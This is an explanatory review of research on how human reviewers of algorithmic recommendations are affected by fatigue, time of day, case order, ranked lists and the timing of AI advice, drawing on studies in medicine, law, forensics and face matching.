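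The vaccination rate was about 44% for appointments between 08:00 and 10:00 and fell to 38.3% at noon. It rose slightly to 40.2% at 13:00, presumably after lunch, and then dropped to 32.0% at 16:00. After adjustment for differences between patients and practices, the odds of vaccination fell by about 5% with each hour. Patients vaccinated the year before did not tend to book earlier appointments, so their booking times do not explain the trend.

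In the third season, three of the practices introduced an intervention called "active choice". When a medical assistant took a patient's vital signs, the software checked whether the patient was due for a vaccine and prompted the assistant to accept or cancel an order. Accepted orders were ready for the clinician to review and sign. An earlier version had also prompted doctors directly, who had complained of alert fatigue.

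Vaccination at these practices rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to the other eight (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 14.3). The software raised the vaccination rate throughout the day, but the rate still fell as the day went on. At 16:00 it was 40%, up from 33% in the two earlier seasons and almost the same as the 41% at 08:00 without the prompt.

The prompt required a choice, so an assistant could not skip the decision by forgetting it. A vaccination could still fail to happen if the assistant cancelled the order, the clinician left it unsigned, or the patient declined. The study recorded only the clinician's final order, so it cannot show which of these became more common. Clinics also tend to fall behind schedule as the day goes on, so the cause may be time pressure rather than tiredness. According to CMAJ, researchers who found a similar decline in cancer screening orders suggested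 that patients seen late in the day may want to leave sooner.

These results are therefore weak evidence that people become less willing to accept an algorithm's recommendation. They show that a time-of-day difference can persist even when a prompt is effective. The three practices chose to adopt the prompt, so the estimate of its average effect is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

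### Automation aids after a night without sleep

In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, sleep loss made people less likely to accept a computer's suggestions. Under the decision fatigue hypothesis, sleep loss should make people more likely to accept them, as it is a more severe strain than a long afternoon.

The researchers asked 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the fault and order a repair. For much of the time, the students had one of two automated aids. The simpler aid suggested a diagnosis and left the repair to the student. The other also carried out the repair once the student had confirmed it. Students could check a diagnosis by opening the system's readings, which took extra effort.

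Each student worked one session between 10:00 and 14:00 and another between 04:00 and 08:00, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. The aid's diagnoses were all correct until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong one. The experiment compared how often rested and sleep-deprived students followed that wrong diagnosis.

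The students rated themselves sleepier at night, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 by day. Yet at night they interacted more carefully with the aids and were less prone to automation bias. The aids also helped them keep up their performance on the main task, and the more highly automated aid helped more. However, they did worse on two secondary tasks, recording carbon dioxide readings and responding to a signal, and were at greater risk of doing worse when they had to go back to managing faults without the aid.

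This is probably because tired people protect the task they consider most important and put less effort into the rest. They may also distrust their alertness and compensate by checking more. Whether reviewers can do the same depends on how much spare time their job leaves. The students faced six or seven faults in each 40-minute block, so they could spend longer checking a diagnosis without falling behind. A technologist with 100 slides to finish has less time for extra checks.

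The design also favoured careful checking, because the researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of mistakes rests on 16 students who saw it by day and 16 who saw it at night. The alarm announced every fault, so the experiment tested how people check a recommendation when they are tired, not whether they stay vigilant enough to notice an unexpected signal after a long wait.

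Radiologists who had to find abnormalities themselves did not manage to compensate. *Fatigue in radiology* describes another experiment in which 12 radiologists and trainees read bone X-rays once during the day and once on the morning after an overnight shift. The area under the curve was 0.926 by day and 0.806 after the night shift, a drop more than three times as large as that after an ordinary day's work.

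## The order in which cases arrive

A reviewer's judgment may depend on the cases they have just seen, which change every few minutes, as well as on tiredness, which builds over hours. A technologist who has just found an obvious cancer may judge the next slide differently from an equally rested colleague who has just passed forty normal slides in a row.

Most studies of such order effects involved people working without an algorithm, so they are indirect evidence about algorithmic review. The main exception is a set of experiments in which fingerprint examiners worked through lists ranked by a database search.

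### How earlier cases can affect the next decision

Contrast makes a case look less like the one before it. A judge who has just heard a very strong asylum claim may find an ordinary one weak by comparison. Assimilation has the opposite effect, so the ordinary claim seems stronger than it is.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of the same outcome must soon end, as when someone who has seen four heads in a row expects tails. A reviewer who has accepted several outputs in a row may start the next one already expecting it to be wrong.

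Over many cases, reviewers can also learn roughly how often targets appear and demand more evidence when targets are rare. This adjustment is sensible if their estimate is right.

| Mechanism | After one clearly abnormal case | After a long run of normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Towards normal | Towards abnormal |
| Assimilation | Towards abnormal | Towards normal |
| Gambler's fallacy | Towards normal | Towards abnormal, more so as the run grows |
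| Adjustment to prevalence | Little change | Towards normal |

Because these pressures conflict, they can cancel out. After forty normal slides, the gambler's fallacy would make a technologist expect an abnormal one, while adjustment to prevalence would make the same technologist expect another normal one. A study that finds no link between successive decisions may have found no order effect, or two opposite ones. (An algorithm's early errors can also change how far people rely on it later, but then they are learning about the algorithm rather than reacting to the last case.)

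### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tests for order effects in three jobs. US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears them in the order they were filed, so a judge's last decision should not predict that the next claim will be weaker. The 357 judges in the data made 150,357 decisions between 1985 and 2013 and granted 29% of the claims.

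The loan officers were experienced bankers in India who judged old applications for an experiment, six to a session. The researchers knew which loans had performed well, so they could identify mistakes. The officers approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5. The baseball umpires called pitches strikes or balls when the batter did not swing. Tracking data recorded where each pitch went, so researchers could identify mistakes here too.

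In all three jobs, people were less likely to make a positive decision (a grant, an approval or a strike) if they had just made one. Slides by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) for an earlier version of *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* give the results for loan officers and umpires after two decisions.

| | Change after one positive decision | Change after two in a row | Decisions reversed |
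|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | −3.3 points | −5.5 points | 1.6% |
| Loan officers | −8.1 points (flat pay) | −7.5 points (all pay schemes) | 2.6% (flat pay) |
| Umpires | −1.5 points | −2.1 points | about 0.6% |

The first column uses one negative decision as the comparison, and the second uses two. The last column estimates how many decisions would have been different without the influence of the previous one. Chen and colleagues calculate this as 2 × *b* × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *b* is the drop after one positive decision and *a* is the overall share of positive decisions. The umpires' figure uses a strike rate of 30% as *a*.

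The asylum figures in the table exclude judges who granted or refused nearly all claims of a given kind, and include only consecutive cases that a judge heard on the same day and that had reached the court by the same route. Across all 150,357 decisions, the drop after a grant was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance (p ≈ .08). The estimates also control for how many of the judge's last five decisions were grants, so they measure the effect of having granted the latest claim rather than an earlier one.

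The reversal was stronger when the cases were alike, the judge was less experienced or the decision was close. Judges were 6.2 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after granting one to someone of the same nationality, compared with 2.0 points when the nationalities differed. The drop was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years' experience and 1.6 points for the others. Umpires were 3.5 points less likely to call a strike after a strike if the pitch passed within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone, but only 0.2 points less likely if the correct call was obvious.

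Incentives seem to matter too. The 8.1-point drop occurred among loan officers who were paid the same whether the loans they approved were good or bad. Among officers whose pay depended on accuracy, the average effect was close to zero. The effect was also smaller among officers who spent longer on a file.

The loan experiment had a flaw, however. Every session contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one more likely to be bad. The officers did not know this, but they knew that about two-thirds of the whole pool was good. Expecting six loans to match the pool is the gambler's fallacy, but in this experiment the expectation would have been correct. The drop was still 7.1 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the current loan, so the officers were not simply responding to worse loans.

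#### Was it the gambler's fallacy or contrast?

The gambler's fallacy and contrast effects both predict that a judge will be less likely to grant a case after granting the previous one. Under the gambler's fallacy, the judge forms an expectation before seeing the next case, while contrast affects how the case looks once the judge sees it.

Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people reason as if each case were drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose a judge imagines an urn of ten claims, three of which deserve asylum. After a grant, two deserving claims remain among nine, so the judge thinks the next one has a 22% chance of deserving asylum. The expected chance is one in eight (12.5%) after two grants and three in eight (37.5%) after two denials. The true chance is 30% every time. The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence, so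 the fallacy has little effect when the evidence is clear.

The gambler's fallacy model predicts that grants should be least likely after two grants, somewhat more likely after a denial and then a grant, and more likely again after a grant and then a denial. If people merely contrast each case with the one before it, the decision before that should make no difference. Compared with their decisions after two denials, asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants, 3.7 points less likely after a denial and then a grant, and 0.8 points less likely after a grant and then a denial. These figures fit both explanations about equally well, because chance could explain both the gap between 5.5 and 3.7 and the gap between 0.8 and zero.

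For umpires, the corresponding drops were 2.1, 1.9 and 0.7 points, and the last is too large to be chance. The call before last therefore mattered, so umpires were not just contrasting each pitch with the one before it, though they may have been contrasting it with the previous two. The loan results are harder to interpret. The slides give a drop of 6.9 points for "approve – reject" and 3.2 for "reject – approve". If these labels run in time order, as the asylum labels do, the gambler's fallacy predicts the larger drop for "reject – approve" instead, although the difference could be chance.

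A better test uses the quality of the previous case. If contrast is responsible, a judge should be harsher on the next applicant after granting a very strong claim than after granting a marginal one. Under a simple gambler's fallacy, the judge would be equally harsh after either. Chen and colleagues controlled for the previous decision and found no sign that judges or loan officers were harsher after a better case.

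That result favours the gambler's fallacy over contrast as the explanation, but this inference depends on measuring quality well. Loan officers had scored each file themselves, which is a fairly direct measure of how good it seemed to them. For asylum claims, the researchers predicted quality from the applicants' characteristics, which miss much of what a judge hears in court. Chen and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

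The case against quotas, or limits people set on their own positive decisions, is stronger. If judges were rationing grants, their decisions would depend on how many they had recently made, not on which decision came last. But the order still mattered when the number of recent grants was the same.

### Pairs of legal cases

The asylum study inferred the effect of order from working records. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments that varied the order directly. The 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople, received pairs of similar life-or-death cases in one order or the other.

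In the first experiment, 199 people decided whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that doctors could transplant his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. The second experiment concerned starving sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In one version, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. In the other, the captain and the mate killed the apprentice in his sleep.

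| Case and favourable decision | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis, request granted | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression, request granted | 21% | 9% |
| Captain killed after drawing lots, survivors acquitted | 63% | 52% |
| Apprentice killed in his sleep, survivors acquitted | 29% | 18% |

The researchers describe the fall for the patient with multiple sclerosis as a shift towards the less acceptable case before it, and the harsher view of the apprentice's killers as a shift away from the more acceptable case before it. The second pattern surprised them because experiments on moral dilemmas had generally found that people's answers to different cases became more alike. They found it again in a third experiment, in which 71% of participants convicted the apprentice's killers when they saw only that case and 92% convicted them after judging the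 captain's.

A simpler possible explanation is that participants became stricter after their first decision, without comparing the cases. In all four rows of the table, people judged the case more harshly when it came second, whatever had come first. The difference was not statistically significant for the captain's case. For the apprentice's case, it was borderline for verdicts but clear in ratings of how reasonable the defence was. Giving one group an unrelated case first would help to separate these explanations, but none of these three experiments did so.

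The third experiment tested whether the captain's case affected verdicts by alerting people to a fairer option. Another group read a prosecutor's argument that the crew could have drawn lots. In this group 75% convicted, which was not significantly different from the 71% conviction rate among participants who had read only the apprentice's case. Knowing about the alternative therefore had much less effect than deciding a case that contained it.

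Most participants in the second experiment (61%) said the first case had not influenced their second decision. Reviewers' own reports may therefore be a poor way to detect order effects.

### Medical images

Research on vision has often found assimilation, in which people tend to see an image as more like the previous one than it really is. This bias is called serial dependence. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) extended this work to medical experts in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* examines the bias with synthetic mammograms, which are realistic images generated by a neural network.

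These studies are compatible with the asylum results, because perceiving an image and deciding what to do about it are different steps. A radiologist might see a faint shadow as more like the tumour in the last scan than it is, but still hesitate to report two tumours in a row because they expect runs to end. The two biases would then have opposite effects on whether the radiologist reports a second tumour.

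### Ranked lists of fingerprints

In the studies so far, no algorithm set the order of the cases, but fingerprint databases routinely do. Police can use an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) to search millions of stored prints for a match to a mark from a crime scene. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, with a score for each. A human examiner then compares each candidate with the mark and decides whether the result is an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

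Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's place in the list affects examiners' decisions. They inserted prepared lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were being studied. This is direct evidence about people reviewing algorithmic output, under more realistic conditions than in most experiments.

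The first of their three experiments used 160 marks of medium or low quality. The software produced a list of 10 candidates for half of the marks and a list of 20 for the other half. The researchers made five versions of each list. One had no matching print, and the others had the match at the top, high in the list (second or third), low (eighth or fifteenth) or at the bottom. They assigned the versions at random, so different examiners compared the same two prints at different places in the list. The examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons across 3,680 lists.

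#### Missed matches

Examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 matching prints (27.4%), either excluding them or calling them inconclusive.

| Position of the match | Matches shown | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 26.2% |
| High | 304 | 28.3% |
| Low | 304 | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 304 | 26.3% |

A match's position in the list had no significant overall effect on whether examiners missed it. They missed 26.2% of matches at the top and 28.6% of those lower down, a difference of 2.4 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 6.5 points, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. The numbers of matches shown were calculated from the published percentages.

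Examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was at the top of the list than when the same print was anywhere else. They were also more likely to miss a match when they compared it quickly. Dror and Wertheim conclude from these results that lower positions cause misses by reducing the time examiners spend.

Their statistical model somewhat supports this claim for quick comparisons. At a speed where it predicts that examiners miss half of the matches lower in the list, it predicts that they miss about 40% of those at the top. But this advantage disappears at speeds where the miss rate is about average, and it reverses at slower speeds. When examiners miss 20% of the lower matches, the model predicts that they miss 24% of the top ones.

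It is also unclear whether haste caused the misses. An examiner who notices a resemblance will probably keep looking to confirm it, while one who sees none will move on. Comparisons would then be short because the examiner had overlooked the match. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between time and errors is only a correlation.

Spending longer on the top candidate may also be sensible, because when an AFIS search succeeds, the true match is usually first on the list. In this experiment, the top candidate was a match in 25% of lists, while fewer than 2% of the other candidates were matches.

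#### False identifications

Examiners made 49 false identifications (0.09% of comparisons), each of which could implicate an innocent person. Most were of candidates in the first two places on the list. The odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10 candidates and by about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

Many of these errors may have been slips. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had identified more than one print in the same list, which cannot be correct. Examiners told the researchers that the likely cause was clicking the wrong button or clicking it repeatedly. The remaining 12 errors were also concentrated near the top of the list, although the trend was not statistically significant in the longer lists (p = .09).

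Similarity may also explain the pattern. The software had ranked the non-matching prints by their resemblance to the mark, and the researchers moved only the true match, so the closest look-alikes were still near the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners also made false identifications when the true match, which should be the most similar print, was further down the same list. But examiners overlooked more than a quarter of the true matches, and someone who has overlooked the match could still be fooled by the best look-alike. There were also only four such errors in the 20-candidate lists that included a match, and none remain when possible slips are excluded.

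The rate in real searches may be higher than 0.09%. The researchers' database held the prints of just over 3,000 people, whereas police databases can hold those of tens of millions and so contain more prints that closely resemble someone else's. An AFIS search produced the print that led to the mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing investigation.

#### Two further experiments

In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled some lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. The odds of missing a match were about 1.5 times as high in the shuffled lists (p = .004). But shuffling also roughly halved the average score displayed beside the matching print, so either the order or the score could have caused the increase in misses.

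There were only 31 false identifications, again concentrated near the top of the lists. The analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists when estimating the effect of position, so similarity could still explain part of the pattern. A separate count for shuffled lists would have been more informative.

The third experiment again varied the position of the match, along with the scores. Position had no significant overall effect on misses (p = .88) or on comparison time (p = .30). The experiment used the same number of matches as the first but did not replicate its clearest result, that examiners spend longer on a match at the top. Together, the experiments suggest that rank can influence examiners, but they don't establish that a low position makes examiners much more likely to miss a match.

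### Queues sorted by risk

Software can sort a day's cases like a fingerprint list, placing those with the highest risk scores first so that urgent ones do not wait. Sorting does not change the total number of targets, but it changes the local prevalence, which is the share of targets in the part of the queue the reviewer is working through.

Take 1,000 cases, of which 10 are targets. Suppose the algorithm is good enough to place eight of them among its 100 highest scores.

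| | Targets in the first 100 cases | Targets in the last 900 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 1 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Score order | 8 (8%) | 2 (0.22%) |

In random order, a reviewer sees a target about once in every 100 cases throughout the queue. In score order, the rate is about one in 12 at first and one in 450 in the last part of the queue. At 70 seconds per case, the average review time on the Genius system, 450 cases take almost nine hours, so a reviewer could work a full day in that last part without seeing a target.

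Low prevalence is a recognised source of error in reading medical images, according to *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*. Signal detection theory suggests why. When targets are rare, most suspicious-looking cases are harmless, so a reviewer who wants to avoid needless alarms has reason to demand more evidence. If the reviewer's view of the relative cost of misses and false alarms stays the same, the best cut-off moves by

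ln(old odds of a target ÷ new odds) ÷ d′

Suppose that in random order the reviewer catches 80% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of normal cases, which gives a d′ of 2.49. In the last 900 cases of the sorted queue, the odds of a target are 1:449, compared with 1:99 in random order, so the best cut-off is 0.61 standard deviations higher. In the first 100 cases, the best cut-off is 0.87 standard deviations lower than in random order.

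| | Random order | Score order, first 100 | Score order, last 900 | Score order, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Targets caught | 8 (80%) | 7.6 (96%) | 1.2 (59%) | 8.8 (88%) |
| Normal cases flagged | about 50 | 20 | 11 | 31 |

A reviewer who adjusts perfectly catches more targets and raises fewer false alarms with the sorted queue, because they use each case's position as information from the algorithm.

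The chance of catching each of the two targets with low scores drops from 80% to 59%. Human review matters most for these cases because the algorithm got them wrong. An institution that relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes could see its overall detection rate rise while its reviewers catch fewer of those mistakes.

The example probably overstates how well sorting would work in practice. It assumes that low-scoring targets are no harder for the reviewer to recognise than other targets, but a tumour too faint for the software to detect may also be hard for a radiologist to see. It also assumes that the reviewer adjusts instantly and by the right amount. A run of obvious cases at the top could create a contrast effect, making a subtle abnormality just below them look normal. The last 900 cases also come when the reviewer has been working longest.

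Sorting also makes fatigue harder to measure, because it changes the case mix during the session. Even if the reviewer in the example never adjusted, the share of cases flagged would fall from about 11% in the first 100 to 5% in the rest. CO-OPS could rule out a changing case mix as the explanation by comparing readers who started from opposite ends of the list, but that comparison is impossible when everyone reads the queue in score order.

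## Early errors, growing reliance and the moment the advice appears

The order of a queue also determines when a reviewer first sees the algorithm make a mistake. A reviewer who sees several errors on the first morning may distrust the system long afterwards, while one who sees only correct outputs may stop checking. Both changes can happen without tiredness, so rest should not reverse them. Most of the evidence is direct, but many participants were members of the public working online, and in several studies the researchers simulated the algorithm.

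### How a lucky start can end the checking

Some change in reliance is simply learning. Suppose a reviewer estimates the system's error rate as

(errors found + 1) ÷ (outputs checked + 2)

which is a standard way to estimate a rate from a few observations. Checking an output takes one minute and missing an error costs twenty, so checking is worthwhile while the estimate is above 5%. A reviewer who finds no errors reaches 5% after 18 outputs and stops checking. One who finds an error in the very first output doesn't reach 5% until the 38th, even if all the others are correct.

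If the true error rate is 6%, checking is always worthwhile, but about a third of reviewers would see no errors in the first 18 outputs and stop checking. They would then miss the later errors that could correct their estimate. A reviewer who happens to see unusually many errors early keeps checking and sees the later correct outputs. In this example, a good first impression is harder to correct than a bad one.

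A primacy effect occurs when early information has more influence than later information. To show one, researchers must find that people who saw the same outputs in different orders still differ after seeing them all.

### Errors first or successes first

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked people to review the outputs of an image classifier for arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, and to rate their trust in it eight times. The classifier was equally accurate for everyone, but some participants saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Among participants who knew about arthropods, those who saw the errors first reported significantly lower average trust. The order made no significant difference among participants without that knowledge, perhaps because they could not tell which outputs were wrong.

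However, an average of eight ratings is weak evidence of a lasting impression. Two people could each have trust that always equals the share of correct outputs so far. If one uses a system that is right 40% of the time in the first half of the session and 80% in the second, and the other sees the reverse, both finish at 60%. Their average ratings would be about 47% and 73%, even though neither gave early outputs too much weight.

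In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had participants query an activity-recognition system and varied the task order so that some saw its strengths first and others its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first formed a more accurate idea of what the system did well, but they made more mistakes because they relied on its wrong answers. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the system. In a related experiment, explaining the system's outputs was not enough to counteract early impressions.

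### Two larger experiments

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues challenged these results in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. They focused on review in which people correct a model's explanations and an algorithm uses the corrections to improve the model. They objected that participants in the 2021 experiment chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) allowed corrections in their experiment and found no order effect across sessions, but they relied on questionnaires, which often predict behaviour poorly.

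Letting participants choose the items is the more serious problem, because two people in the same group may then see different evidence. Being unable to correct outputs matters less outside this kind of review, since many reviewers can only accept or override them.

Pesenti and colleagues used blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box around it attributed to a fictitious AI. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. The researchers measured what share of the true face area the participant's box covered (feedback accuracy) and what share of the AI's box it covered (agreement).

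In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images in one session. The AI was right on 60% of the images overall for every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session, depending on the group. Participants were then told that the model had been updated, and everyone saw the same second set, in which the AI was right on 60% of the images.

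| | More errors early | Errors spread evenly | More errors late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One session** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Two sessions, results from the second** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with all boxes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
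| Trust and perceived accuracy (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Order had no detectable effect on trust. The gap between the groups with early and late errors was about 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second.

The quality of feedback was also nearly the same whether the AI had started well or badly. Order mattered only in combination with whether the AI's box was right, and the differences were small and inconsistent. In the second experiment, for example, people scored 0.68 on wrong boxes if their AI had started badly and 0.70 if it had started well.

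The clearest effect was on agreement in the first experiment. When a difficult image had a wrong box, people who had encountered more errors early agreed with the AI less than the others. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect. The difference was five percentage points, which is about half a standard deviation because people varied little on this measure.

The timing of the wrong boxes makes this interpretation doubtful. The early-error group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half of the session, while the late-error group saw 12 of 16 in the second half, so the comparison is mostly between early and late judgments. People may have rejected more wrong boxes because the AI had just made several other mistakes, or because everyone becomes more accepting as a session goes on.

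The second experiment avoids this problem because everyone judged the same images in the same order in the second session. The order used in the first session had no significant effect on agreement in the second. But participants believed that the model had just changed, which gave them a good reason to disregard its record. A reviewer who returns to the same software the next day has no such reason. Participants could also check each box by looking at it, so they had little to gain by trusting the AI.

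The trust results from 2020 and 2026 are compatible, because trust may follow a system's record while people are using it and still end up at the same level once they have seen the same outputs. The 2021 finding that people who saw a system's strengths first made more mistakes is harder to dismiss, and is also closer to work in which checking takes effort.

### Reliance that grows over repeated sessions

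In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), Zhang and Reicherts review their own research and report that overreliance, the acceptance of wrong recommendations, increased as people kept using an AI. The finding comes from *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong, Liu and Butz, 2023). Overreliance increased even when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period, which should be less tiring than the long sessions common in this field.

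Tiredness within a session probably doesn't explain that increase, because participants had time to recover. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that people find it hard to stay engaged when a system gives them a complete answer. Participants might also have formed a habit, learned that the AI was usually right, or lost interest in the experiment. The review reports the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't be used to predict how much reliance would grow over months of work.

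Reviewers' behaviour at the start of each new session could help separate learning from fatigue. Mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial largely returned to their original recall rate after a break, whereas reliance that grows through learning should resume where the last session ended.

During Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, the criterion fell for people who received recommendations, alone or with explanations. It did not fall significantly for people who worked unaided or for those who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. All the groups lost feedback after the tenth puzzle, so neither time on task nor the loss of feedback can explain the shift by itself.

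Recommendations may still have mattered more once feedback stopped, because people could use them as a substitute for it. Benk and Miller do not report a significant shift for another group, which received a recommendation together with tools for exploring alternatives. As in the Wuhan colonoscopy study, a significant change in only some groups does not show that the groups differed. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that recommendations can change a reviewer's criterion within 20 cases.

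Withholding the recommendation slowed people down. Those who explored the evidence without one averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

### Advice before or after the reviewer's judgment

The timing of advice also matters within a single case. In an advice-first workflow, the reviewer sees the algorithm's output together with the case. In a judgment-first workflow, the reviewer records a provisional decision, then sees the output and can revise the decision. Researchers often call these one-step and two-step workflows.

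The usual argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the advice is that it prevents anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgments towards it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) supported this idea with an experiment in which delayed advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Later experiments have produced conflicting results.

#### The influence of a red flag

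In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested both workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this advice from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

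The radiologists' final decisions matched the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its advice first and 89% when they made their own judgment first (p = .04). But the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have matched it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative, and radiologists reported 71% of them when they saw the advice first and 65% when they judged first (p = .07).

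Findings scored close to the 60% cut-off give the best evidence of anchoring. A finding scored at 59% should be almost as likely to be present as one scored at 61%, but only the second has a flag. When radiologists saw the advice first, they reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. When they made their own judgment first, they reported 25% and 40%.

The judgment-first group rarely changed their answers after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point rise probably reflects differences between the findings. The advice-first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a rough measure of the flags' influence.

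Seeing the advice first made less difference when the stakes were high. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged findings that needed immediate care when they saw the advice first, compared with 65% when they made their own judgment first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing the critical findings.

#### What reviewers do when the AI disagrees

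Two experiments from 2026 tested members of the public. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 students and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 11 of the 15.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In their third experiment, each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 after seeing advice and 40 where they answered first. When they answered first, the advice appeared only if it contradicted their answer.

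| | Dog X-rays | Student records | Face matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 19 radiologists | 298 members of the public | 86 members of the public |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 94% | 73% | 92.5% |
| Final accuracy, advice first | 91% | 73% (both workflows combined) | 92.3% |
| Final accuracy, judgment first | 90% | 73% (both workflows combined) | 93.2% |
| Changed their answer when the AI disagreed | 5% | 35% | 44% |
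| Extra time for judgment first | None detected | About 19% | A second decision on 15% of pairs |

The advice-first accuracy for face matching and the share of pairs needing a second decision were calculated from the published percentages.

The studies differ most in how often people changed their minds. The radiologists kept their first answer in 95% of disagreements with the AI, so they rarely adopted its mistakes but also rarely benefited from its correct answers. They may have been more confident in their own judgment than members of the public were, or more reluctant to reopen a finished diagnosis.

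In the student records experiment, asking people to make their own judgment before seeing the advice increased overreliance. Their odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 1.6 times as high as when they saw the advice first (p = .001). For example, if people accepted 40% of wrong recommendations with advice first, they would accept about 51% with judgment first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into their own choice were more open to the advice that followed.

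This result rests on only four wrong recommendations, which were the same for everyone. In the judgment-first group, 33% of the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice were wrong, so some participants who "accepted" a wrong recommendation had already reached the same answer. The increase is still surprising, because answering first was supposed to make people more resistant to bad advice.

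The experiment also supports the objection to measuring reliance with questionnaires. Self-reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (r = .25). Overall, the choice of workflow did not significantly affect reported trust, even though it affected acceptance of wrong advice.

#### Mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share

The face-matching results show how a judgment-first workflow can improve overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's mistakes through. Converted to counts per 1,000 pairs, the published percentages give:

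| | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment right | 827 | 56 |
| Pairs on which advice appeared | 98 | 56 |
| Changed to the AI's answer | 58 | 9 |
| Final answer right, judgment first | 885 | 47 |
| Final answer right, advice first | 869 | 54 |

People were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. Having people answer before they saw the advice therefore produced 16 more right answers among the pairs that the AI judged correctly.

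But it produced seven fewer right answers on the 75 pairs that the AI got wrong. On 19 of them, the person's first answer was also wrong, so there was no disagreement and the software showed nothing. On another nine, the person switched from the right answer to the wrong one. People ended up with the wrong answer on about 38% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 28% when they saw the advice first.

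Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. The 0.9% counts only cases in which the advice appeared. If the mistakes that people and the AI shared are included, people agreed with a wrong AI in 2.8% of decisions, more than in the advice-first condition. An institution that audits only disagreements would miss these shared mistakes.

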